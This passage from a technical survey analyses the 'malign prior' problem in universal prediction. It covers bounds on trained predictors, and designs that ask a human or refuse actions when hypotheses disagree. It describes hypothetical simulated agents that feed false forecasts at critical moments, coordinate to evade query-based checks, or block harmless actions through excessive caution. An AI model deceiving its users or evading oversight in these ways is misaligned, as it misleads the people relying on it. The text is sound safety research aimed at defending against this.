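They suppose that somebody picks a source at random, with probability given by its weight in the prior, and generates a sequence from it. The ideal mixture ξ has the lowest possible expected log loss on such sequences. A learned predictor ρ has a slightly higher expected loss, by at most η bits over the whole sequence. Developers who train a network to minimise log loss on data like this are trying to reduce η.

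Now fix one source μ with weight w. Li and Teng prove that the total expected squared error of ρ on data from μ, adding up the errors for every possible next symbol, is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term also applies to the ideal predictor. The second arises because μ generates only a share w of the mixture's data. If ρ's expected excess loss over the whole mixture is η, all of it could come from this share, and the excess on μ would then be η/w. Under the universal prior, w is at least 2^−K(μ), so the second term can be as large as η × 2^K(μ).

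The table shows the limits for η = 10^−6, a millionth of a bit.

| Complexity of the source | Limit for the ideal predictor | Limit for the learned predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 bits | 7 | 11 |
| 20 bits | 14 | 23 |
| 30 bits | 21 | 1,210 |
| 50 bits | 35 | 1.2 billion |
| 100 bits | 69 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

For sources of more than about 25 bits, the approximation matters more than the source's complexity. For a 100-bit source, the second term stays below 100 only if η is less than about 10^−28.

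A more careful proof could not remove the second term, because Li and Teng show that for infinitely many sources, some predictor within η of the ideal has a total error of this order.

### How the error hides

The proof uses a deterministic source whose sequence begins with a string to which the mixture assigns a very low probability, q. For example, the source might output 100 bits that have no description much shorter than themselves, then zeros forever.

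The bad predictor copies the ideal one except after this opening, where it assigns probability 1/2 to each of the next N bits as long as the data keep following the source's sequence. Replacing a forecast with 1/2 adds at most one bit of expected loss in the situation where the replacement happens. Under the mixture, each such situation has probability at most q, so all N replacements together add at most qN bits. The predictor can therefore make η/q replacements, rounded down, and keep its expected loss within η bits of the ideal predictor's.

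On data from the chosen source, the unlikely opening always occurs, and each of the N forecasts assigns probability 1/2 to a bit that is certain, adding 1/2 to the total squared error. If q is about 2^−K(μ), the total is about half of η × 2^K(μ), which matches the upper limit apart from a constant factor. Most of the work in the full proof is finding infinitely many sources with such an opening.

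With η at 10^−6 and q at 2^−100, N is about 1.27 × 10^24. A machine making a billion predictions a second would forecast 1/2 for 40 million years, even though a short program generates the data and the ideal predictor would soon have learned to predict them.

The same calculation applies to forecasts that are confidently wrong, which Li and Teng do not discuss. A forecast that assigns the true outcome a probability of 2^−10 adds at most 10 bits of expected loss where it occurs, so the predictor can make a tenth as many of these as coin-flip forecasts. After an opening that occurs once in a billion sequences, an η of 10^−6 allows 1,000 coin-flip forecasts or 100 confident errors. If the opening occurs once in a thousand sequences, the same η does not allow even one coin-flip forecast when the ideal predictor is nearly certain.

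Li and Teng prove that, averaged over sources by their weight in the prior, the learned predictor's total squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η ln 2, or about 7 × 10^−7 here. The bad predictor satisfies this bound. Its error on the 100-bit source is about 6 × 10^23, but that source has a weight of about 2^−100, so it adds only 5 × 10^−7 to the average.

The proof uses a fact about weighted averages. The average squared distance of several numbers from any number x equals their average squared distance from their mean, plus the squared distance between the mean and x. At each step, the ideal forecast is the weighted mean of the sources' forecasts, so replacing it with the learned forecast increases the average squared distance from the sources' forecasts by exactly the squared difference between the ideal and learned forecasts.

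It seems reasonable to infer from Li and Teng's work on rare sources that a learned predictor's guarantee is weakest in situations that are both rare and important, though they don't mention high stakes. A first war between two new kinds of state, or a decision to hand power to a new kind of machine, would make up almost none of the data, so a predictor could be wrong about all such cases and still predict very well on average.

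The theorem is about the worst predictor within η of the ideal, and training does not search for that predictor. A network uses the same parameters for common and rare situations, so what it learns from the common ones may help with the rare ones, but the training loss would not show whether it has.

### Training on rare cases

Li and Teng also consider a user whose problems come from a different prior than the training data. If no source is more than C times as likely for the user as it was in training, the learned predictor's extra error is at most

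ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

compared with an ideal mixture that uses the user's own prior. For a family of sources that made up a billionth of the training prior, C is a billion and the limit is about 950. If developers make the family 1 percent of the training data and the network again comes within a millionth of a bit of its new target, the limit falls below 5. Li and Teng offer this as a reason to add synthetic data about important but uncommon tasks.

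The remedy works only for situations that somebody anticipated and can generate truthful data about. It would be much harder to apply to a kind of decision nobody has faced before.

Another remedy is to train the predictor to minimise the average squared log loss, which gives very large losses more weight. The bound then contains √(η/w) instead of η/w, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length, and η now measures the excess in the new objective. With the same numbers as before, the square root reduces 10^24 to 10^12, which is still too large for the guarantee to be useful.

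Changing the universal machine also weakens the guarantee more for a learned predictor than for the ideal one. If an interpreter of c bits connects two machines, switching between them adds about c bits to the ideal predictor's regret. For a predictor trained on the first machine's prior and used on the second's, the limit on regret contains a term proportional to 4^c × η. With an interpreter of only 20 bits and an η of 10^−6, 4^c × η is about a million.

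These theorems take η as given, but with finite training data η can be infinite. Li and Teng's example is a learner that must choose between "always 0" and "1 with probability one quarter" after training on tosses of a fair coin. If every toss in its training data happens to be a 0, it chooses "always 0", and its loss is infinite on the first 1. By contrast, the part of the expected squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows, though this result covers only test sequences of the same length as the training ones.

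### What trained networks have shown

The theory is partly a response to an earlier experiment. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random programs. If the programs are generated by coin flips, their outputs follow the universal prior, so a network that perfectly minimised its log loss on enough of this data would become the universal predictor. To make this practical, the researchers limited each program to 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells. The target was therefore a cut-off version of the prior, which approaches the full one as the limits rise.

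The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes, on sequences of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks had lower regret. All the networks beat a benchmark based on the length of the program that generated each sequence, even without access to the programs. The researchers describe this benchmark as loose. Transformers trained this way also did slightly better than untrained guessing on a separate set of algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

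In another test, the data came from random sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The exact Bayesian mixture is computable for these sources, and the largest transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time) matched it almost perfectly. The exact mixture also works on longer sequences. At 1,024 bits, four times the training length, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did much better.

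Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. They note that if an approximation's error is at most some ε at each step, those errors can simply be added to Solomonoff's bound. Li and Teng's result shows why training does not guarantee this condition. Training limits the average error over the mixture, which does not limit the error at each step on every source.

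The same group's follow-up, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), is a review with no new experiments. They argue that language models are best understood as approximate Bayesian predictors that have learned to find the process behind their data. Their evidence includes Chinchilla, a model trained on text, which compressed images to 48 percent of their original size, compared with 62 percent for the image format PNG. But they also cite tests in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that every Bayesian predictor meets on data whose order doesn't matter. They say the gap between real networks and the ideal is still large, and that the theory gives no guarantee for inputs unlike the training data.

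A result in the review shows what Li and Teng's theorem could mean in practice. On bits from a coin whose bias changes at unannounced times, trained networks came within about a hundredth of a nat of the exact mixture's total loss over 256 steps. By the construction above, a network that close could predict 1/2 at every remaining step after any opening run of bits that occurs in fewer than about one in 18,000 sequences. Nobody has reported these networks doing this, but their average scores cannot rule it out.

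It is also unclear whether ordinary language models favour short programs at all. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a low log loss does not show that a model weights programs by 2 to the minus their length, because a model can exploit statistical regularities without such weighting. Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and found that simple functions came up exponentially more often than complex ones. They measured simplicity with a standard compression method that looks for repeated phrases. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees little reason to treat that measure as a stand-in for the universal prior.

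His doubt matters for the malign prior objection. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a compressor that looks for repeated phrases can barely shorten them. The same may be true of the history of a universe with simple laws. If a network's bias toward simplicity resembles the compressor's, the network does not assign such a universe a higher probability just because a short program generates it.

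### Charging programs for their time

The malign hypotheses in Christiano's argument run far longer than any practical time limit would allow. Under such a limit they have no weight, so the argument in its original form fails.

Christiano's version of the intended hypothesis also exceeds the limit, because it simulates our universe from its laws. The remaining programs are shortcuts, which predict the camera's output from patterns in its data.

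A speed prior is a less drastic alternative that gives a program less weight the longer it runs. A simple version halves the weight each time the running time doubles. By dominance, the regret against any program, in bits, is then at most its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. For a program that needs 10^15 steps, the running time adds about 50 bits to this bound, which weakens the guarantee only slightly.

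For the same reason, the time penalty reduces the agents' influence only to a limited extent. A program that runs for 10^120 steps gets a penalty of about 400 bits. If a malign hypothesis takes 10^30 times as long as the intended one, because it has to run a second universe inside the first, its penalty is about 100 bits larger. That would cancel the lead of the 900-bit malign hypothesis over the 1,000-bit intended one in the earlier example. But a 900-bit malign hypothesis with a 400-bit time penalty would still have far more weight than a fast shortcut of 5,000 bits. A steeper penalty would reverse this, but it would also weaken the guarantee relative to every benign program that needs a long calculation.

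So time penalties can remove these agents, but how well they work depends on how much of the guarantee the user is willing to give up. nostalgebraist objects that agents cannot aim their influence at a predictor that favours fast programs, which is further reason to think that the original story does not describe practical predictors.

### Fast programs with goals

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubts that favouring speed removes the danger. One reason for doubt is that a goal-directed program does not need a universe to evolve in, since it could be the kind of capable reasoner that worried Gillen. If the data are complicated enough, such a reasoner may be one of the quickest ways to predict them, and a time penalty would then favour it over slower methods.

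Such a program has to describe the reasoner itself, whereas Christiano's agents arise from the laws of their universe without a separate description, so it would probably be much longer. It also competes with reasoners of similar length and speed whose only goal is accurate prediction, and a time penalty does not favour either kind. The doubt is therefore justified, but it concerns a different danger, and the arguments about simple universes and output channels are little help in estimating how likely that danger is.

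Kosoy makes the broader claim that the original problem will probably reappear in any powerful reasoner that meets her three conditions, whether or not it uses the universal prior. Such a reasoner only has to think about what simulators in general would want, without running their universe. A time penalty would not prevent this if such thinking is quick, but Steiner expects the thinking to be very hard.

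Steiner's view fits the current evidence better, since nobody in this debate has produced a computable predictor whose forecasts changed because of reasoning about simulators. The experiments with random programs could hardly have produced one, because no civilisation can arise in 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells. But Kosoy's claim is about reasoners more capable than those networks, so the fact that the problem didn't appear in them is weak evidence against the claim.

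For trained networks, the rare failures that Li and Teng's proof allows are a more immediate reason for concern than simulators. A predictor with an excellent record could still be badly wrong at an unusual moment, even if no program in the mixture contains anyone who wants it to be wrong.

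## Can a predictor be built that withholds corrupted answers?

A malign hypothesis can do harm only if it disagrees with the intended hypothesis at a critical moment. Averaging the hypotheses' predictions hides this disagreement. Several proposed designs would instead give an answer only if every hypothesis that is still plausible supports it.

### Act on agreement, otherwise ask

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this idea to an imitator, a program that learns to act as a particular person, called the demonstrator, would. Each hypothesis is a possible rule for how the demonstrator chooses actions, given everything that has happened so far. The hypotheses could be all programs that run in linear time, each weighted by 2 to the minus its length, which would make the imitator computable.

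At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the hypotheses' weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a threshold that the user sets.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives to that action, and it takes the action with that probability.
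4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose a clinic uses an imitator to answer yes-or-no questions in place of a doctor. The imitator has three hypotheses, and it keeps all three because they meet its threshold of 0.05. The hypotheses nearly agree on routine questions but disagree on a critical one.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of "yes", routine question | Chance of "yes", critical question | Weight if the doctor then says yes |
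| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malign | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| Intended | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.738 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.246 |

On the routine question, the imitator outputs yes with probability 0.8 and no with probability 0.1, and queries the doctor with probability 0.1. On the critical question, it outputs yes with probability 0.01 and no with probability 0.05, and queries the doctor with probability 0.94. An ordinary mixture would have output no with probability 0.61. If the doctor says yes, the malign hypothesis falls below the threshold and no longer affects the imitator's answers.

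As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never gives an answer on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator's replies to requests can at most double an answer's total probability. In the example, the chance of a "no" rises from 5 percent to about 10 percent.

### What the theorems limit

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator has at most an α/w chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight.

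The proof tracks 1 divided by the true hypothesis's current weight. Each new observation multiplies this quantity by the mixture's probability for that observation, divided by the true probability. Averaged over the true probabilities, that factor is at most 1, so the quantity never rises in expectation. It starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. While it stays below 1/α, the true hypothesis has a weight of more than α, so the predictor keeps it.

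In the clinic, α/w is one in six. If the doctor had answered no to the critical question, which had a 5 percent chance of happening, the intended hypothesis would have fallen to a weight of 0.024 and dropped out. A lower threshold would make the hypothesis less likely to drop out.

The theorem on requests for help concerns the imitator's probability of asking at each step. If there are A possible actions, then

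expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ A × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

The imitator may continue making requests forever, but its probability of making one must approach zero. For the clinic, the expected sum is at most about 1.5 million. Each step with at least an even chance of a request adds at least 1/8 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 12 million.

In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator asked for help far less often than the theorem allows. The demonstrator was a travel agent recommending restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly did not match their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses and a threshold of 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The theorem's limit for the same set-up is about 2 × 10^50 requests.

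The other main theorem concerns unlikely events. Suppose an event would have had probability p over t steps if the demonstrator had chosen every action. Write S for the limit on requests above. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true hypothesis stays among those it keeps, is at most

t²S / (ln(t²S/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²S/p)^(1/3)/3))³

This limit approaches zero as p does, but very slowly. With the clinic's numbers and 1,000 steps, it falls below 1 only for events that the doctor would cause with a probability below about 10^−4,900. Over such a short run, doubling the probability at every step gives a better limit, which falls below 1 once p is below about 10^−301. The theorem gives the better limit after a few million steps. Neither limit would reassure a user worried about events with a probability of one in a million.

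These results assume that the demonstrator's true rule is among the hypotheses. The theorem on unlikely events also assumes that an action has the same effects whoever chose it. Unlike earlier theorems about imitation, the results do not require independent data or a world that restarts after each mistake. The imitator can also be a larger program than the person it models, which avoids the usual difficulty with a predictor that is part of the world it predicts.

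The design blocks the last step of the attack, in which the user acts on a false forecast. But it needs somebody who can supply the right answer on request. A doctor can say what the doctor would do, but nobody can supply next year's camera data yet. If the user wants to know what a person in a sealed room will conclude after a year of thought, the user would have to wait a year for that person's answer.

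For ordinary prediction, the predictor could withhold the uncertain part of its forecast and wait for the data. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squared withheld probabilities has the same limit as the sum of cubes above.

### How low must the threshold be?

If the clinic had set its threshold at 0.4, the imitator would have kept only the malign hypothesis, because the intended one has just a third of their combined weight. With no other prediction that could differ from the malign one, the imitator would have answered no to the critical question with 99 percent probability, without asking anyone.

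In the earlier example of a 900-bit malign hypothesis and a 1,000-bit intended one, the malign hypothesis has 2^100 times the prior weight of the intended one, so the threshold must be about 2^−100 or lower. To keep the chance of excluding the true hypothesis below 1 percent, the threshold must be another hundred times lower. The limit on the number of requests then rises to about 10^128 for a yes-or-no choice.

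Ruling out a single malign hypothesis would not take so many requests, because the imitator makes a request the first time the hypothesis deviates, and the demonstrator's answer eliminates it. But a very low threshold also admits a huge number of other hypotheses, each of which can cause its own request.

Christiano gave an example in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper. Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions to make. On most decisions, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the right answer. But on one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses support the same catastrophic answer and only the correct one disagrees. In both cases one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, so the predictor cannot distinguish them and has to ask for the right answer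 every time.

Protecting every answer therefore takes a number of requests that grows in proportion to 1/w, while the universal predictor's bounds on total error grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. For a source of that complexity, 1/w is about 10^301 and its logarithm is 1,000 bits.

Cohen agreed that the dependence could be no better than 1/w, and that the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the example was unrealistic. At first, each observation would probably eliminate at least half of the hypotheses that outweighed the truth, so the predictor would need relatively few requests. Once the surviving hypotheses all predicted well, the number of further requests would depend on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight. He also expected malign hypotheses to deviate at similar times, because some decisions matter more than others, and one request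 could then eliminate many of them.

Christiano doubted that the ratio would be small. If the hypotheses are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended one needed 100 more bits than a malign one. There would then be about 2^100 ways to pad the malign program with 100 spare bits, each giving a malign hypothesis no longer than the intended one.

Cohen expected the difference to go the other way, arguing that a malign hypothesis also has to determine when to deviate. Christiano replied that a part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and run it.

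They also disagreed about timing. Christiano argued that a user limited to a billion requests cannot cover the two billion best opportunities for deception, so some competent malign hypothesis would deviate at one where a request was unlikely. Cohen answered that a low enough threshold makes the predictor send a request whenever any of these hypotheses deviates. Using up the user's patience would help only the malign hypotheses that deviated later, so none would gain by deviating first.

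Hubinger suggested that the malign hypotheses might cooperate by all predicting perfectly until the predictor dropped the true hypothesis. Cohen replied that they could not force it out this way. The chance that the predictor drops the true hypothesis is at most α/w, however the other hypotheses behave.

### Kosoy's version

Kosoy accepted that the ratio was the problem and sketched an algorithm whose number of queries to the demonstrator depends directly on it. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, every answer is 0 or 1, the true hypothesis has prior weight at least δ, and all the malign hypotheses together have weight at most ε. The predictor discards every hypothesis with weight below δ. At each step, it totals the weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. It answers only if one total exceeds the other by more than ε or all the surviving hypotheses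 agree, and otherwise it asks the demonstrator.

Malign hypotheses cannot produce a lead of more than ε, so removing them would never change an answer given on that basis. When the predictor asks, the two sides are nearly equal, so the reply eliminates about half of the remaining weight. This can happen only about log₂(1/ε) times before the total is close to ε. After that, each request eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, and only about ε/δ of those can be left. So

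number of requests ≈ log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ, up to a constant factor

If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^−1,000 and the malign hypotheses together have 1,024 times that weight, the formula gives about 2,000 requests. If they have 2^100 times that weight, it gives about 10^30 requests.

Cohen liked the sketch but was less sure that it would extend to a demonstrator who sometimes acts at random. Christiano expected it to extend, with an overhead of about the square of ε/δ. He agreed that it settled the deterministic case but saw three remaining problems. He thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more. Practical algorithms may also run only one hypothesis most of the time, so running enough of them to check for disagreement could take far more computation. And many systems might stop to ask at the same moment, when waiting was itself dangerous.

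Kosoy first answered that if malign hypotheses really had that much weight, people would probably be living in a malign simulation and would have more serious problems. She later withdrew this argument because a simulation hypothesis can gain weight just by explaining why the predictor is at a point suitable for an attack.

The sketch also assumes that a predictor is safe if it uses any part of the prior that contains no malign hypotheses. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. The number of requests now depends mainly on the malign lead, but the user still has to know an upper bound on that lead before choosing ε.

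### Taking the most cautious plausible estimate

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for keeping hypotheses to decide whether an action is safe. It compares this to consulting a committee on which one unknown member has the correct theory. The members' average opinion might be too optimistic, but the correct theory cannot predict more harm than the most pessimistic member does.

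Their strongest result for data that need not be independent requires a threshold of less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. Here δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every time and for every action under consideration:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept theory

A system can therefore reject any action for which the right-hand side is too high. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler rule works after enough observations, using the theory with the highest product of current weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

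Unlike the error bounds, this result covers forecasts that nobody scores, such as the farming cooperative's forecasts for barley it never planted. If the true theory is among those kept, its warning counts even when nobody has tried the action.

However, it protects only against false reassurance. A malign theory that predicts disaster from a harmless action can block that action, and if nobody takes it, no data will refute the theory. Agents who wanted people to surrender in a dispute could make every alternative look catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, noting that harmless actions might be classified as harmful under some simple theories, no matter how much data is collected. They suggest that a mentor demonstrating safe actions might help.

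One test of the method used a simulated game with ten levers, in which an unusually high reward makes the machine explode. There were 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards, all with the same prior weight, so a 95 percent guarantee would need a threshold below about 1 in 20,000. Over 10,000 rounds, very low thresholds blocked almost every lever, so the player rarely died but earned little. Thresholds near 1 blocked few levers and led to frequent deaths. At thresholds in between, the method did about as well as using the average estimate of harm, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. A threshold strict enough for the guarantee may therefore leave the user very few permitted actions, even when the true theory is among those considered.

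### Honest reports of a possibly corrupted posterior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the plan for Scientist AI, a research programme that aims to build a predictor with no goals of its own. The system would have no freedom in choosing its outputs, because each would have to be its best estimate of a conditional probability. People could use it for research or as a safety check on other AI systems.

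*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the programme. The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset that separates facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, but an article counts only as evidence that its author made certain statements. Training would push the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on those data. Training would never reward a forecast for its effects on the world.

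One of their propositions is that, with enough training, the share of questions on which the predictor is overconfident approaches zero. Overconfidence here means giving a claim a probability above 95 percent when the exact posterior gives it less than 90 percent, or making the corresponding error for probabilities near zero. The proof is short because it assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask. Any such error requires a gap of more than 5 percentage points, and the share of questions with a gap that large approaches zero by assumption. The predictor could still be overconfident on rare questions.

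The proposition compares the predictor with the posterior, not with the truth. In the example of 900 and 1,000 bits, the posterior assigns almost all of its probability to the false answer, so a predictor that reported the posterior exactly would satisfy the proposition and still mislead the user.

The main safety theorem has the same limitation. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, with a safety check in place, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. The posterior is the judge of those odds. The theorem states that

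probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, at most one in a billion trained predictors would be dangerous.

The inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because causing a major harm would take many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward coordinating them. Their example has 100 conversations with 100 critical turns each. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. But the theorem does not assume independence, and nobody has measured R or C for a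 real system.

This argument addresses a predictor that acquires goals during training. Simulated agents inside a hypothesis are a different danger, because they corrupt the posterior that the predictor is trained to match. Bengio and colleagues separately state, as an additional assumption, that the exact posterior is safe to use.

The 2026 results also assume that some correct model of the world is among the hypotheses, but they do not require it to keep any particular share of the weight. The 2024 bound on harm needs a threshold low enough to keep the true theory, whereas the 2026 results avoid this requirement by guaranteeing only agreement with the posterior. Their example of a suitable prior favours short descriptions of causal models, which is the kind of prior that the malign prior objection concerns.

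They briefly consider a posterior dominated by a malicious agent. They reply that people could detect the agent by asking the predictor to explain the data. The predictor would also expect the agent to cause harm, which would make the safety check stricter.

The second part of this reply works against a saboteur who plans to do visible damage. It works less well against simulators who want to make a dangerous action look safe, because their hypothesis predicts that the user will observe no harm. Matolcsi's Oracle predicted that the President would be satisfied after the surrender. The first part is more promising, since an Oracle that had to explain its forecast would have mentioned the simulators, but it works only if the predictor can state its reasons and somebody reads them before acting.

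The Scientist AI design also deals with self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the two in the earlier bank example, each of which would have been accurate. Bengio and colleagues let a separate program choose between them, using explicit rules that people can inspect. Those rules may favor the forecast that leads to less harm. This would prevent agents from choosing the bank's failure unnoticed, if the predictor's estimates for both options were sound.

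### Reducing the malign lead

All the designs that compare hypotheses work better if the malign hypotheses start with less of an advantage. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post by the researcher Jessica Taylor, divides the task into giving the correct hypothesis a weight comparable to the malign ones' and acting cautiously when the hypotheses disagree.

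For the first part, the commenter suggests letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code while adding almost nothing to their length. A hypothesis could then include the instruction "find the place where this code is running" instead of specifying the location of a sensor. This reduces the advantage simulators get from the length needed to specify that location. But simulators can run copies of the code too, so the shortcut also helps a program find their copies.

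If the predictor made the anthropic update itself, the agents would lose their original advantage, but the aliens' zoo planets would still be a problem. Taylor doubts that a speed prior would solve it, since a hypothesis could reason abstractly about whether Earth is a zoo without simulating a universe. A commenter asked how such a hypothesis could predict what the aliens would write without simulating them, and the post has no detailed answer.

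Neural networks without weight sharing impose a harsher penalty, because every step of a calculation needs its own parameters. Taylor credits Christiano with observing that these networks are probably benign. Applying the same physical law a billion times would take a billion sets of parameters, so simulating a universe would be heavily penalized even if its laws were simple. But any useful calculation with many repeated steps would be penalized just as heavily, and the predictor would lose much of what made the universal prior attractive.

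A user could also choose the universal machine at random. This would stop agents from gaining an advantage by selecting users whose machine happens to favour their universe, since most random choices would not favour it. Xu guessed that this selection gave the agents 20 to 30 bits. The agents would keep their other advantages, including the one from copying only important data. A random machine might also need a long interpreter for the intended hypothesis, so a random choice does not guarantee that the malign hypotheses would have a smaller lead over it.

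In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy proposed randomising only the rule that turns a universe into data. Her prior first picks a program in the usual way, then passes its output through a randomly generated automaton, a machine with a finite but possibly very large number of states. This prior already penalises rules little for being long if they are easy to compute, as the rules for reading a camera are. Simulators would therefore gain little from a channel that is easier to describe.

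Christiano had tried something similar and found a problem with enormous universes that carry out every possible calculation. The reading rule could then pick out the desired calculation, so the whole hypothesis would move into the rule, which was supposed to carry no penalty. Kosoy answered that any particular automaton is still improbable, so this trick would make the hypothesis less probable than writing it as an ordinary program. She thought it should be possible to prove that two agents with this prior, in the same universe and with similar information, would reach similar conclusions, but she did not give a proof.

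Christiano was wary of trying to write down a better prior, because any remaining flaw might give an attacker an opening. He preferred to build a predictor that could notice whatever the agents inside its hypotheses had noticed, such as the importance of a particular decision. Kosoy thought many flaws would be harmless, because agents from universes that a biased prior favours would tend to share the bias and therefore aim at the wrong users.

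Her infra-Bayesian physicalism, from November 2021, makes a deeper change by having each hypothesis describe the physical world together with the results of computations, rather than predict the data from one sensor. The agent uses this description to work out where its own program is running. There is no output channel to control and no sensor to locate, so the theory is meant to remove the advantage that agents get from explaining why the data come from this particular place. The "infra-Bayesian" part lets a hypothesis leave some of the world undescribed, which weakens the assumption that the list of hypotheses contains a complete and correct one.

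Earlier in 2021, Kosoy wrote that infra-Bayesian ideas resolved many philosophical confusions about where an agent finds itself, but that some details needed more work and she could not yet fully specify the right prior. A physicalist agent would still have to respond to Matolcsi's argument, which does not depend on an output channel.
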